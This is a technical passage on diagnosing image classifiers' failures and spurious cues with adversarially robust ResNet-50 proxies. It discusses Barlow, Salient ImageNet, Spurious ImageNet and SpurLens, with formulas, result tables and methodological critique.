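Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always looking at real images too. For the hummingbird classifier, the picture of the feeder gives good reason to suspect that the robust network relies on feeders. Confirming this requires covering the feeders in real photographs and checking that the "hummingbird" score falls relative to the scores for other classes.

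## Using a robust model's features to predict where a standard model fails

The engineer can make a data claim about her classifier without assuming that it works like the proxy. Singla and colleagues built a method called Barlow for finding such claims.

### How Barlow works

Barlow needs a set of labelled images and two networks. The first is the inspected model, the classifier whose errors the analyst wants to explain. The analyst runs every image through it and records whether each prediction is correct. The second is a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3, from which the analyst takes the 2,048 penultimate-layer activations for each image. When the inspected model is a standard one, Barlow does not use the robust network's own predictions.

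The analysis covers one class at a time. It can group pictures by label, to find which pictures labelled "purse" the model missed, or by prediction, to find which pictures the model called "purse" were something else. The engineer's worry about empty feeders calls for grouping by prediction, since an empty feeder that her classifier calls a hummingbird is a false alarm.

Barlow then ranks the features by their *mutual information* with the errors. Let $E$ be 1 if the inspected model got a picture wrong and 0 otherwise, and let $F$ be the activation of one neuron. The mutual information is

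$$I(E;F)=H(E)-H(E\mid F),$$

where $H(E)$ is the uncertainty (entropy) about whether the model erred, and $H(E\mid F)$ is what remains of it once the activation is known. The 20 highest-ranked features go into a decision tree, which sorts pictures by asking whether a given feature is above or below a threshold. Singla and colleagues allow at most three such questions in a row, because people cannot keep long rules in mind. Each end point of the tree, called a *leaf*, is a group of pictures that share a short rule.

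A person learns what the features are only at this point. For each feature, Barlow displays the six pictures that activate the neuron most, with heatmaps showing where in each picture the activation comes from. It also displays a *feature attack*, a visualization made by changing each of these pictures to activate the neuron more strongly. Heatmaps alone can be ambiguous. For one feature, they marked a monkey's body in one photograph, its tail in another and its face in a third, while the feature attack amplified the limbs and tail.

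### The purse example

Singla and colleagues use two numbers to describe a group of pictures $C$, its *error rate* and its *error coverage*:

$$\mathrm{ER}(C)=\frac{\text{errors in }C}{\text{pictures in }C},\qquad \mathrm{EC}(C)=\frac{\text{errors in }C}{\text{all errors under analysis}}.$$

A useful leaf scores well on both. A leaf with three pictures, all wrong, has a perfect error rate but explains almost nothing. The *base error rate*, BER, is the error rate before any split. To score a whole tree, they average the error rates of its leaves, weighting each leaf by its coverage. They call the result the *average leaf error rate*:

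$$\mathrm{ALER}=\sum_l \mathrm{ER}(C_l)\,\mathrm{EC}(C_l).$$

ALER is the expected error rate of the leaf containing one of the model's errors, chosen at random.

For a standard ResNet-50 and pictures labelled "purse", the base error rate is 0.3085. The best single split uses neuron 1456, whose visualization shows buckles. Where its activation is below 0.3641, the error rate is 0.4179, and this leaf covers 0.6409 of the errors. The tree's ALER is 0.3433. Singla and colleagues do not give the error rate $e$ of the other leaf, but it follows from these figures:

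$$0.4179\times0.6409+e\,(1-0.6409)=0.3433,\qquad e\approx0.21.$$

The model misses purses about twice as often when the buckle feature is low. Of the roughly 1,300 ImageNet training pictures of purses, about 615 fall in the low-buckle leaf, and the model misses 257 of them. The other leaf holds about 685, of which the model misses 144.

Searching 2,048 features for the best one was bound to turn up some difference by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain one this large, because the gap in error rate between the two leaves is about eight times its standard error. The gap is still modest. The model misclassifies 42% of the low-buckle purses and a fifth of the others, and knowing a purse's leaf removes only about 4% of the uncertainty about whether the model will misclassify it. If used to predict individual failures, the tree would predict none, because the error rate is below one half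 in both leaves. Singla and colleagues intend the rules as guidance for engineers, not as predictions, which is why they score trees by ALER instead of accuracy.

These errors come from the training set. Singla and colleagues chose it because the validation set has only 50 pictures per class, which leaves too few errors to analyse. But the model has already been fitted to the training pictures and their labels, so the ones it still gets wrong are likely to be odd, ambiguous or mislabelled. Its errors on them may differ from those it will make in use. For this reason, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) ran Barlow and three similar methods on held-out pictures in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*.

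### Why robust models look easier to diagnose

Singla and colleagues tested how often Barlow finds a high-error group of images, using a standard ResNet-50 and the robust one. For each model, they built a tree for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and took the leaf with the highest product of error rate and coverage. They counted the leaf as valid if its error rate was more than 10 percentage points above the base rate and it covered more than 20% of the errors.

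| Grouping | Tree depth | Valid leaf, standard model | Valid leaf, robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| By label | 1 | 59.6% | 97.7% |
| By label | 3 | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| By prediction | 1 | 21.1% | 78.7% |
| By prediction | 3 | 64.9% | 80.4% |

With a single question, the robust model's errors are far easier to describe than the standard model's. Singla and colleagues offer this as an extra reason to deploy robust models, since they may be simpler to debug. A less flattering explanation for at least part of the gap is that the robust model makes more errors.

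To pass the validity test, a leaf's error rate must exceed the base error rate by 10 percentage points. If the leaf's error rate is $r$ times the base rate $b$, the increase is $b(r-1)$, so the same $r$ passes more easily when the base rate is high. The low-buckle leaf has an $r$ of 1.35 and passes narrowly, with an increase of 10.9 points. In a class with a base rate of 10%, a leaf with the same $r$ would have an error rate of 13.5% and fail. Robust models have higher base rates because they are less accurate. For purses, the base rate is 72.8% for the robust model and 30.9% for the standard one.

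ALER depends on the base rate too. If a leaf holds a share $s_l$ of the pictures, its coverage is $s_l\,\mathrm{ER}(C_l)/\mathrm{BER}$. Substituting this into the definition gives

$$\mathrm{ALER}-\mathrm{BER}=\frac{\sum_l s_l\,\mathrm{ER}(C_l)^2}{\mathrm{BER}}-\mathrm{BER}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{ER})}{\mathrm{BER}},$$

where the variance is taken over pictures. Doubling every leaf's error rate quadruples the variance and doubles the base rate, so the score doubles although the relative pattern is the same. A fair comparison therefore has to match classes on base error. Singla and colleagues did look at this, and report that the robust model still has the better ALER − BER when the base rates are similar. So the higher base rate cannot be the whole explanation, though they give no matched version of the valid-leaf shares, and nobody can tell from the table how much of that gap would survive.

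The rest probably arises because the features are the robust model's own neural features. Once the label is known, they fully determine whether the robust model is right, whereas the standard model's errors can be related to them only through the content of the pictures. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that the robust model's advantage is unsurprising for this reason.

In that light, the standard model's figures are quite good. With trees of depth 3 and images grouped by label, Barlow finds a valid leaf in 90% of classes, as often as for the robust model. The robust model's features can evidently sort the standard model's misses. They do less well on its false alarms, where Barlow finds a valid leaf in about a fifth of classes at depth 1 and two thirds at depth 3. These shares are somewhat optimistic because Barlow fits each tree and scores its leaves on the same images.

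### From correlation to use

Barlow's results for a standard model are claims about the data, and Singla and colleagues say so when they describe the features as "attributes of the data". But they also write that a model may overemphasize the buckle and be unable to recognise a purse without one, which is a claim about the model's behaviour that the error rates do not establish.

Suppose the buckle has no effect on the model's predictions, and the model misses purses in 10% of clear photographs and 60% of cluttered ones. If 64% of the low-buckle photographs are cluttered, and 22% of the others, the error rates in the two leaves are 42% and 21%, matching Barlow's results. Such a split is plausible because a buckle shows up when the purse is large, sharp and facing the camera, which should also make the purse easy for any classifier to recognize. In this scenario, painting a buckle onto a cluttered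 photograph would not change the model's prediction.

Some of Barlow's other findings suggest this reading even more strongly. For "tiger cat", the standard model's error rate rises from 50% to 88% when a feature named "face close up" is low. The model may rely heavily on cats' faces, but pictures without a close-up face also often show a cat that is far away or turned away from the camera, which makes it harder to recognise by any means.

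The result for the swimsuit class "maillot" is odder. Singla and colleagues list water as a spurious correlation for this class and suggest adding training pictures with more varied backgrounds. But the rule links high values of the water feature to a rise in errors, from 66% to 76%. A model that took water as a sign of a swimsuit should do better on pictures with water. Water may push the model towards another label, or the swimmers may be mostly submerged. The correlation fits both explanations, which call for different remedies.

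The distinction matters when an engineer chooses a remedy. Adding pictures of purses without visible buckles could help even if clutter is the real cause of the failures. Singla and colleagues also suggest masking the buckles in the training pictures, which helps only if the model relies on them. If it doesn't, masking removes a harmless detail and the cluttered purses remain as hard to classify as before.

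A model can also use a cue without making errors that reveal it. If it recognises every hummingbird at a feeder because of the feeder, the feeder neuron has no errors to correlate with. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) raises this objection.

Because Barlow uses the inspected model's errors, its results are at least tied to that model, unlike an explanation of the proxy alone. When Singla and colleagues inspected the robust ResNet-50 instead, the best split for purses used a feature they named "strings", and the best split for tiger cats used "green background" instead of the close-up face. An engineer who had studied only the proxy's failures would have looked for purses without strings. This is weak evidence that the two models rely on different things, since each tree shows only the best feature and the robust model's base error on purses is more than twice as high. But it does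 show that a list of the proxy's failure modes can't replace a list of the deployed model's.

### What people make of the rules

"The model struggles with purses that have no buckle" is a person's interpretation of the rule "feature 1456 below 0.3641", which only describes a neuron's response to images. The interpretation can be wrong even when the rule is right. Singla and colleagues saw no buckle in any of a random sample of the failures in the low-buckle leaf. But they don't report how many of the about 358 purses that the model classified correctly in the same leaf had buckles. Without that comparison, the sample gives little evidence about why the model failed.

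Singla and colleagues tested how well people understand the features by asking 312 crowd workers to describe them in a few words. The workers gave 5,971 answers about 1,200 visualizations, or about five per visualization. For a feature from the class "greenhouse", the descriptions were nearly the same ("plant", "leafy greens", "bunch of plants"). For one from "scuba diver", they included "tube or human", "monkey-like" and "square face". The paper lists both among the examples that workers found easy to describe, so reported ease is a poor guide to agreement. Workers agreed more about pictures with few, prominent objects. The study did not run the same test on a standard network's features, so it cannot measure how much adversarial training improved people's understanding of the features.

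A second study asked 14 practitioners to use Barlow's output for debugging. The model they debugged was the robust one, where the features are the model's own and the failure patterns are strongest. The study therefore has little bearing on the engineer, who wants to use a robust network's features to debug a standard model. Nor did it check whether the practitioners' conclusions were true, as Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) point out in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*

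Johnson and colleagues ran that check for two later methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, which also search for groups of pictures with many errors. Fifteen students with some machine learning training looked at such groups and described where they thought the model, a standard ResNet-18, did badly. The researchers then gathered other pictures that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 points below its accuracy on the class. Of the 136 descriptions they could check, 51% were correct. The share was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for a control in which people saw randomly chosen errors.

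A description that fitted most of the pictures in a group was no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures shown matched the description, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% overall for the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suspect this happens because the methods pick out the failures within a larger group. If a model recognises 90% of zebras photographed with people, a method that returns only the other 10% makes it look as if the model can't recognise any zebras photographed with people.

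Barlow is less prone to this problem because its leaf contains every picture that satisfies the rule, including those the model got right. But the problem returns when a person puts the rule into words, because purses with a low value on neuron 1456 are not the same set of pictures as purses without a buckle. To test that description, someone has to find purses without buckles by eye and count the model's errors on them.

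### How much Barlow finds

Plumb and colleagues tested whether Barlow can find failures that a standard model is known to have. They generated simple pictures of coloured shapes and trained ResNet-18 networks to detect whether a picture contained a square, but mislabelled every training picture of certain kinds, such as those with an orange striped square and some text. Each network then failed only on those kinds. Across 100 set-ups, Barlow found 43% of the planted failures, while the other three methods found 64% to 88%. Only 3% of the groups Barlow returned were false discoveries.

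Plumb and colleagues then planted failures in networks trained on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. Barlow found 9% of these failures, the lowest share of the four methods, and PlaneSpot found the highest, 48%.

Much of this trouble seems to come from the decision tree, not only from the robust features. The planted failures in the shape pictures involved five to seven attributes each, too many for a tree of depth 3 to describe. When Plumb and colleagues tuned the tree's depth on separate set-ups, it found 7% of the failures at depth 3 and 48% at depth 11, but the rules at depth 11 were unreadable. Tree depth is a weaker explanation for the COCO results, because those failures involved only one or two objects. Domino also takes its features from a network other than the inspected one, and it found 38% of the COCO failures, so a method can use another network's features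 and still work. But Barlow and Domino were both more sensitive than the other two methods to which attributes defined a failure. An outside network evidently captures some attributes better than others, and an engineer cannot know in advance whether her model's failures involve the ones it captures badly.

On this evidence, the failure groups Barlow reports for a standard model are probably real, at least on simple images, but a short list of them is not evidence that the model has few faults.

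More recent methods make the same kind of data claim without a robust network. *PRIME* (2023) first labels each picture with human-readable tags, then looks for combinations of tags on which the model does badly and checks the drop in accuracy on unseen pictures. *GH-ESD* (2025), a method for object detection and segmentation, uses a language model to help propose failures in words, a vision-language model to collect matching cases, and a statistical test to verify the failures. These methods don't need a robust network because any attribute detector can support a data claim. Starting from words also means that people don't have to guess what a neuron responds to.

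A correlation between a feature and a model's failures doesn't show that the model uses the feature, however good the feature detector is. Singla and colleagues call for causal studies of the failures that Barlow finds, which would involve changing the attribute and observing the model's output. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) do something similar for medical scans in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*. They use a generative model to show how a scan might have looked with a different scanner or a different recorded sex, while largely preserving the patient's anatomy, and then test the classifier on the generated scans. The equivalent test for purses would use pairs of photographs that differ only in the buckle.

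## Spurious cues found in robust models and tested on standard ones

Testing a behaviour claim requires pictures that separate the cue from the object, to show which one the deployed model follows. Two groups have built large collections of such pictures for ImageNet, and both took their list of cues from a robust ResNet-50. Singla and Feizi added noise to the part of each photograph that contains the cue. Neuhaus and colleagues searched for photographs that contain the cue but not the object.

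### Choosing cues without looking at errors

Barlow misses cues that cause no errors. Singla and Feizi avoid this by ranking features by how much they contribute to the class score. For class $k$ and neuron $j$ of the robust network, the importance is

$$\mathrm{IV}_{kj}=w_{kj}\,\overline{R}^{(k)}_j,$$

where $\overline{R}^{(k)}_j$ is the neuron's mean activation over the training pictures that the robust network assigns to class $k$. They kept the five most important neurons in each of 232 classes, which makes 1,160 pairs of a class and a neuron. The classes are those that a standard and a robust ResNet-50 classify best and worst, so they aren't a random sample of ImageNet.

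Five crowd workers judged whether the neuron in each pair responds to the main object, a separate object or the background. Singla and Feizi first defined a spurious feature as anything one could remove without changing the label, but workers then counted a dog's limbs as spurious, since a dog with hidden limbs is still a dog. So the final version asked whether the feature is part of the object. The majority judged 160 of the 1,160 pairs spurious, and 93 classes had at least one such pair. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five neurons were spurious. Wang and colleagues later extended the survey to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious pairs in 357 of them.

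Some of these votes were close. For one neuron of the class "Alpine ibex", three workers thought it responded to the mountain behind the animal and two thought it responded to the ibex itself. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that four of the five neurons for "groom" respond to very similar photographs, yet the workers called three of these neurons spurious and one core.

### Noise on the water and noise on the duck

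For each pair, Singla and Feizi took the 65 training photographs of the class that activate the neuron most. They turned the neuron's activation at each place in the picture into a mask $m$, with values from 0 (no response) to 1 (strongest response), and added random noise in proportion to it:

$$x' = x+\sigma\,(z\odot m).$$

Here $z$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\sigma$ sets the noise's strength. Most of the tests on single features used a $\sigma$ of 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The researchers used the robust network only to supply the masks, then ran standard models on the altered photographs and recorded how far accuracy fell.

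The most striking result is for "drake", the male duck. A standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the unaltered drake photographs correctly. Noise on any one spurious region, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any one core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. These figures come from 65 photographs per feature. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region.

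A cue's importance to the robust network predicted these losses poorly. When noise was added to cues that rank first for their class in the robust network, the standard ResNet-50 lost 1.5 points for "bullet train", 3.1 for "red-breasted merganser" and 27.7 for "hippopotamus", even though the merganser and hippopotamus cues share the same neuron. If the noise test measures reliance at all, an engineer can't tell how severe a fault is from the proxy's weights.

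It is doubtful that the test measures reliance. Singla and Feizi chose a noise level at which a person can still see everything in the picture, so the noise does not remove the water. The ResNet-50 may have stopped recognising the drake because it needs the fine texture of ripples, or because noise makes the water resemble some other class. Its answer depends on that region in both cases, but water counts as evidence for a drake only in the first. A model that relied on the water's overall blue colour might also pass the test, because noise barely changes the average colour of an area.

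The amount of noise is another possible confound. A mask covering half of a 224 by 224 colour picture adds noise with an $\ell_2$ norm of about 69, and one covering a twentieth adds about 22, so water will usually receive more noise than a head. Singla and Feizi repeated the comparison with the average noise norm roughly equal across regions, and report similar trends. This check answers the objection fairly well, because equal totals give the smaller region more noise per pixel. It does not account for redundancy, since a duck with a noisy head still has a clean body and tail, while noise on the water may leave no clean water.

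The masks are also crude. The activation map of a ResNet-50 is a grid of 7 by 7 cells, which the method stretches to the size of the photograph, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels and the edges of a region are approximate. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that a mask may not cover its feature completely. It can also cover part of the object, which matters most when the noise is strong. They report that noise with a $\sigma$ of 2 on the spurious regions lowers accuracy from 100% to about 40% for "triumphal arch" and almost to zero for "ostrich". At that strength, a mask value of 0.1 on the ostrich would add noise of 0.2 to it, nearly as much as the full noise level in the drake test.

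Singla and Feizi then combined the masks and compared four standard models: ResNet-50, Wide ResNet-50-2, EfficientNet-B4 and EfficientNet-B7. At every noise level, accuracy fell by similar amounts in all four whether the noise was on core or spurious regions. Singla and Feizi conclude that these models don't distinguish between the two kinds of region. But a test that couldn't distinguish between them would give the same result. Coarse masks overlap, workers gave different labels to near-identical neurons, and noise anywhere in a picture lowers accuracy somewhat.

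Wang and colleagues, who include both Singla and Feizi, found the scores undesirably sensitive to the strength and norm of the noise. They also warn against comparing different models this way, because only some models train on noisy pictures. Instead of adding noise, they tried greying out a region, blurring it, or cutting it into patches and rotating each one. The accuracy losses of a standard ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer had a correlation of 0.724 across the 5,000 pairs. This suggests that two quite different standard models treat the same regions alike, although altering a large region lowers every model's accuracy more than altering a small one, which by itself would produce some correlation.

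### Sorting photographs instead of altering them

Wang and colleagues also built a test that uses unaltered photographs. They sorted the 50 validation photographs of each class by how strongly the robust network's spurious neurons respond to them, and compared a model's accuracy on the top ten and the bottom ten. All 89 models they tried did worse on the bottom ten, by 10 to 30 points on average over the 357 classes. The adversarially trained models did worse there than their accuracy on the top ten would predict. They selected the photographs without using any standard model, so the result does not depend on choosing pictures that are known to fool standard models.

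This is still a correlation of the kind that Barlow finds. A photograph of an otter out of water may be unusual in several other ways, any of which could make it hard to classify. One further experiment suggests that general difficulty is not the whole explanation. When Wang and colleagues retrained only the final layer of five models on the training photographs that show least of the cue, the gap shrank by 10 to 20 points and overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on photographs that the model had misclassified barely reduced the gap. If the photographs with little of the cue were merely difficult, other difficult photographs should have helped about as much, though many of the misclassified ones may have wrong labels.

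The paper also relies heavily on the finding that models agree about which classes have large gaps. The average correlation between two models is 0.69, which Wang and colleagues take as justification for using one robust network to reveal the biases of models in general. This figure probably overstates the agreement, because all the models were tested on the same twenty photographs per class. With ten photographs at each end and an accuracy of around 80%, the gap for one class has a standard error of about 18 points. If three of the bottom ten happen to be blurred, the gap grows for every model. The overall gap doesn't have this problem, because such chance differences average out over 357 classes.

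In 15.7% of the classes, models are less accurate when the spurious cue is more visible. Their accuracy on car wheels is on average 54.2 points lower in photographs that show a lot of the car, because "car wheel" competes with several labels for cars. The robust network does treat the car's body as evidence for "car wheel". An engineer who relied on that alone would look for her classifier's errors in photographs of wheels with no car around them, where models are in fact more accurate.

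### Class-wise neural PCA

Neuhaus and colleagues set a stricter standard for what counts as a fault. A bird feeder is a *correlated* feature of hummingbirds if it often appears with them but also appears without them. It becomes *spurious* when the classifier picks it up as a sign of hummingbirds. This need not be a problem, since people use context too. The feature is *harmful* only if it alone can make the classifier predict "hummingbird" when no hummingbird is present.

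Spurious cues can cause two kinds of error. The classifier may assign a label to a picture that belongs to none of its classes, as when it labels an empty feeder "hummingbird". Test accuracy doesn't reflect this error because the test set contains no empty feeders. The classifier may also confuse two classes that share a cue. Jets of water appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so classifiers label many fountains "fireboat".

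To find candidates, they looked at combinations of neurons instead of single ones. Neuron $j$ of the robust network contributes $w_{kj}R(x)_j$ to the score of class $k$. The list of all 2,048 contributions is $\psi_k(x)$, and its average over the training pictures of the class is $\bar\psi_k$. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction $v_1$ in which the lists vary most around that average, then the direction $v_2$ perpendicular to it in which they vary most, and so on. If only some of the hummingbird photographs contain a feeder, that difference is likely to show up as one of the directions.

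The score is the sum of the contributions, so one can split it exactly among the components:

$$f_k(x)=\text{constant}+\sum_l \alpha^{(k)}_l(x),\qquad \alpha^{(k)}_l(x)=s_l\,d_l(x).$$

Here $d_l(x)=v_l^{\top}(\psi_k(x)-\bar\psi_k)$ measures how far picture $x$ lies from the average along $v_l$. The factor $s_l$ is the sum of the entries of $v_l$ and gives the rise in the score per unit of that distance. So $\alpha^{(k)}_l(x)$ is how much component $l$ adds to the score of $x$, compared with an average picture of the class.

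For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues visualized the 128 components with the most variance, changing a grey image by at most 30 in $\ell_2$ norm for each one. They kept the ten visualizations to which the robust network gave the highest probability of the class, a measure that depends on the scores of all the classes rather than just one. A researcher inspected these ten alongside the five training photographs that score highest on each component, with heatmaps for all the images. Going through all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours. The first researcher marked 337 components as spurious, and a second removed those the two disagreed about, which left 322 components in 233 classes.

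### Photographs with the cue and without the object

For the test, Neuhaus and colleagues chose 100 of the cues, each from a different class. For each cue, they ranked photographs from OpenImages, a collection of nine million, by the value of the relevant component. From the top of each ranking, they collected 75 photographs in which two people agreed that the cue was present and the object absent. They call this dataset Spurious ImageNet.

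They score a classifier by whether it gives the class a higher probability when the object is really there. For a validation photograph $x$ of class $k$ and a photograph $s$ with only the cue, both chosen at random, the *area under the curve* (AUC) is

$$\mathrm{AUC}_k=P\big(p_k(x)>p_k(s)\big),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$. A classifier that does not rely on the cue should score 1. A score of 0.5 means that it cannot tell a hummingbird from a feeder, and a lower one means that it tends to prefer the feeder. The table gives the mean over the 100 classes.

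| Model | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 82.8% | 0.748 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.8% | 0.893 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
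| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| BEiT-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 88.6% | 0.921 |

No standard model reaches a perfect score of 1, so the spurious cues carry over from the robust network, even to architectures unlike a ResNet, such as ViT-B and VOLO-D5. Their effect is weaker in the standard models. The robust network scores 0.37 below perfect, compared with 0.12 to 0.25 for standard models trained only on ImageNet and 0.08 to 0.11 for those pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

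Part of that difference almost certainly comes from the robust network's lower accuracy, about 24 points below the standard ResNet-50's, rather than from the cues. The AUC depends on the probabilities for real hummingbirds as much as on those for feeders, and a less accurate classifier gives low probabilities to many real hummingbirds. Suppose two classifiers both give every feeder a probability of 0.3, but one gives 85% of real hummingbirds a higher probability than that and the other only 60%. Their AUCs are 0.85 and 0.60, although they treat feeders identically. Accuracy doesn't explain everything, since ResNet-101 is slightly more accurate than the standard ResNet-50 but scores 0.10 lower.

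A model can also have a high AUC and still mislabel most photographs of a spurious cue. ConvNeXt-L with ImageNet-21k pretraining scores 0.93 for "quill", where the cue is handwriting. Yet it labels more than 70% of the handwriting photographs "quill", with only slightly lower confidence than for real quills. For "puck", its AUC is 0.69, and it labels all 75 photographs of the cue "puck". Neuhaus and colleagues suggest that the puck is so small in the training photographs that the classifier has learned the players and the rink instead.

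Labeling a bird feeder "hummingbird" may not show a fault in the classifier. ImageNet's 1,000 labels don't include "bird feeder", so the classifier has to assign another label, and a person choosing from the same list might well pick "hummingbird". The photographs of bees on a feeder are better evidence of a fault, because the robust network and three standard ones labeled them "hummingbird" even though "bee" is on the list.

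Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, which has separate labels for feeders, flags and eucalyptus, raises the scores, as one would expect if the missing labels were part of the problem. ViT-B scores 0.931 with the larger label set and 0.917 after fine-tuning on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. But a few classes, such as "flagpole" and "bakery", hardly benefit, and their AUC can still be as low as 0.5 after fine-tuning. If the engineer's classifier was pretrained this way, a proxy trained on ImageNet alone would overstate most of its faults and get a few about right.

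### How the choice of photographs affects the scores

Neuhaus and colleagues also required that at least two of four classifiers predict the class for each of its 75 photographs. The four were the robust ResNet-50 and three standard networks, ResNeXt-101, EfficientNet-B5 and ConvNeXt-B. Since only one of the four is robust, every photograph in the collection was misclassified by at least one standard network. The three standard networks' average error rate on these photographs is therefore at least one third, whatever the networks rely on.

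This makes sense for building a hard test set, but it weakens the collection as evidence that cues transfer. A cue that fooled only the robust network would have yielded no photographs, so it could not have been among the 100. The collection shows that many of the robust network's cues also fool standard models, but not what share of the 322 do.

An earlier stage of the same project provides limited evidence. For each of a few classes, Neuhaus and colleagues checked the 625 top-ranked photographs that the robust network assigned to the class. They counted those that lacked the object but that all three standard networks also assigned to the class. The counts ranged from 77 (12%) for "hummingbird" to 179 (29%) for "freight car", where the cue is graffiti. The true rate of agreement must be higher, because the count excluded photographs that did contain the object. Many of the 77 showed red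 flowers, since OpenImages has few photographs of hummingbird feeders, and the researchers had to search Flickr for more. So red flowers, which also appear in the visualization of the feeder component, can be enough on their own to make standard networks label a photograph "hummingbird".

Models not used in the filtering provide a cleaner test. Among models trained only on ImageNet, those from the same families as the three standard filters score 0.78 to 0.83. Most others, including the standard ResNet-50, ViT-B and VOLO-D5, score 0.85 to 0.88, and ResNet-101 is the one clear exception at 0.748. The filter would produce this pattern, which suggests that 0.85 or a little more is a fairer figure for an ordinary ImageNet model than the 0.80 of ConvNeXt-L, a larger version of one of the filters. Even 0.85 probably exaggerates the reliance somewhat, because standard models tend to make the same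 mistakes, so a feeder that fooled ResNeXt-101 is more likely than the average feeder to fool ViT-B.

The choice of photographs also biases the comparison against the robust network. The ranking used that network's own component, so the top photographs are the ones to which it responds most extremely. Another network that relied on feeders just as much, but responded most to slightly different pictures of them, would score better. Because of this bias and the effect of accuracy on the AUC, the gap between 0.630 and 0.850 is an unreliable measure of how much more weakly the standard models rely on the cues.

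Neuhaus and colleagues avoided all of this filtering in one small check, which they ran to test a repair method called SpuFix. They gathered ten photographs each of feeders, canals with buildings and American flags without consulting any model. The robust network labelled six of the feeders "hummingbird", eight of the canals "gondola" and seven of the flags "flagpole". They do not report the figures for a standard network, which are the ones the engineer would want.

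### Newer models

In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) gave the Spurious ImageNet photographs to multimodal language models, which accept a picture and a written question. They asked each model whether the object was in the picture and compared its answers with those for random ImageNet photographs.

| Model | "Yes" when only the cue is present | "Yes" on random photographs |
|---|---|---|
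| GPT-4o-mini | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2-VL | 9.5% | 1.1% |
| Llama-3.2 | 11.0% | 2.1% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 12.5% | 2.2% |

These models date from 2024 and are several generations old, but they differ from a robust ResNet-50 about as much as a vision model can. The ResNet's cues still make them report objects that aren't there five to eleven times as often as random photographs do. This comparison favors the cues, since a feeder among flowers has more in common with a hummingbird than a random truck has. The error rates are low, however. Asked a yes-or-no question, the models correctly answered no at least 87% of the time, an option that a classifier with 1,000 labels doesn't have. Much of the harm in the earlier results may therefore come from forcing the classifier to choose a label.

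Hosseini and colleagues also used Hard ImageNet, which has 15 classes with strong spurious cues and ranks its photographs by how strongly a robust network's spurious neurons respond to them. They compared how often each model recognised the object in the 50 photographs with the most of the cue and in the 50 with the least. The two rates differed by 5.8 points for Qwen2-VL, 6.3 for GPT-4o-mini, 7.5 for LLaVA-v1.6 and 12.1 for Llama-3.2.

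The robust network's ranking does pick out photographs that these models find harder, although the missing cue may not be the reason. Only the gap for Llama-3.2 is clearly above the paper's random baseline, which is 5.3, 9.1, 7.4 and 8.5 points for the four models in the same order, but that baseline is the *largest* gap among 16 random rankings of each class. It is appropriate for a method that tries many cues and keeps the best. The robust network's ranking was fixed in advance, so it should be compared with a single random ranking, which has an expected gap of zero. If the variation is roughly normal, the largest of 16 values lies about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation is then 3 to 5 points for one class and about 1 point for an average over 15 classes, which puts all four gaps several standard errors above zero.

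### Cues that never became candidates

Every cue in these tests came from a neuron or component of a robust network. The tests can therefore show that a standard model shares a given cue, but not how many cues it uses that the robust network does not. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their set of spurious features may be incomplete. Wang and colleagues say their larger set may be incomplete too, mainly because they inspected only five neurons per class.

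Even as lists of what robust networks respond to, the two collections have large gaps. The survey of single neurons had found no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, including "hummingbird". When Neuhaus and colleagues applied their PCA to the same robust network that Singla and Feizi had used, the feeder appeared among the first five components, although none of the five most important neurons shows it. An engineer who checked the neurons one by one would have found nothing wrong with "hummingbird" because her method missed the feeder, even though the proxy responds to it.

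Methods that start from something other than a robust model can find some of the same cues. *Corner Cases* (2025) erases the object from ImageNet photographs, fills the hole with background, and uses the edited images to judge how spurious each class is. Its list of highly spurious classes includes "gondola", which is also in Spurious ImageNet. Hosseini and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name things that often appear with an object, used an object detector to find them, and kept the one that most affected the model under test. For LLaVA and the object "bird", the strongest cue was a feeder.

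On Hard ImageNet, cues selected from GPT-4's suggestions produced gaps of 12.6 to 15.0 points for GPT-4o-mini, LLaVA-v1.6 and Llama-3.2, compared with 6.3 to 12.1 for cues from the robust network's ranking. Keeping the best of many suggestions inflates the GPT-4 gaps, but they exceed the best-of-16 random baseline by 3.5 to 6.5 points, and that excess is probably real. For Qwen2-VL, the two approaches produced nearly equal gaps of 5.9 and 5.8 points. For the other three models, at least, the robust network's ranking seems to have missed cues that matter, including some that a language model could guess without seeing any photographs.

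## What the robust proxy leaves out

Adversarial training stops a network from learning certain cues, so inspecting more of the proxy's neurons will not reveal them. The engineer assumes that these missing cues make no difference to her diagnosis. Whether she is right depends on what the cues are and how much a standard model relies on them.

### Useful features and robust features

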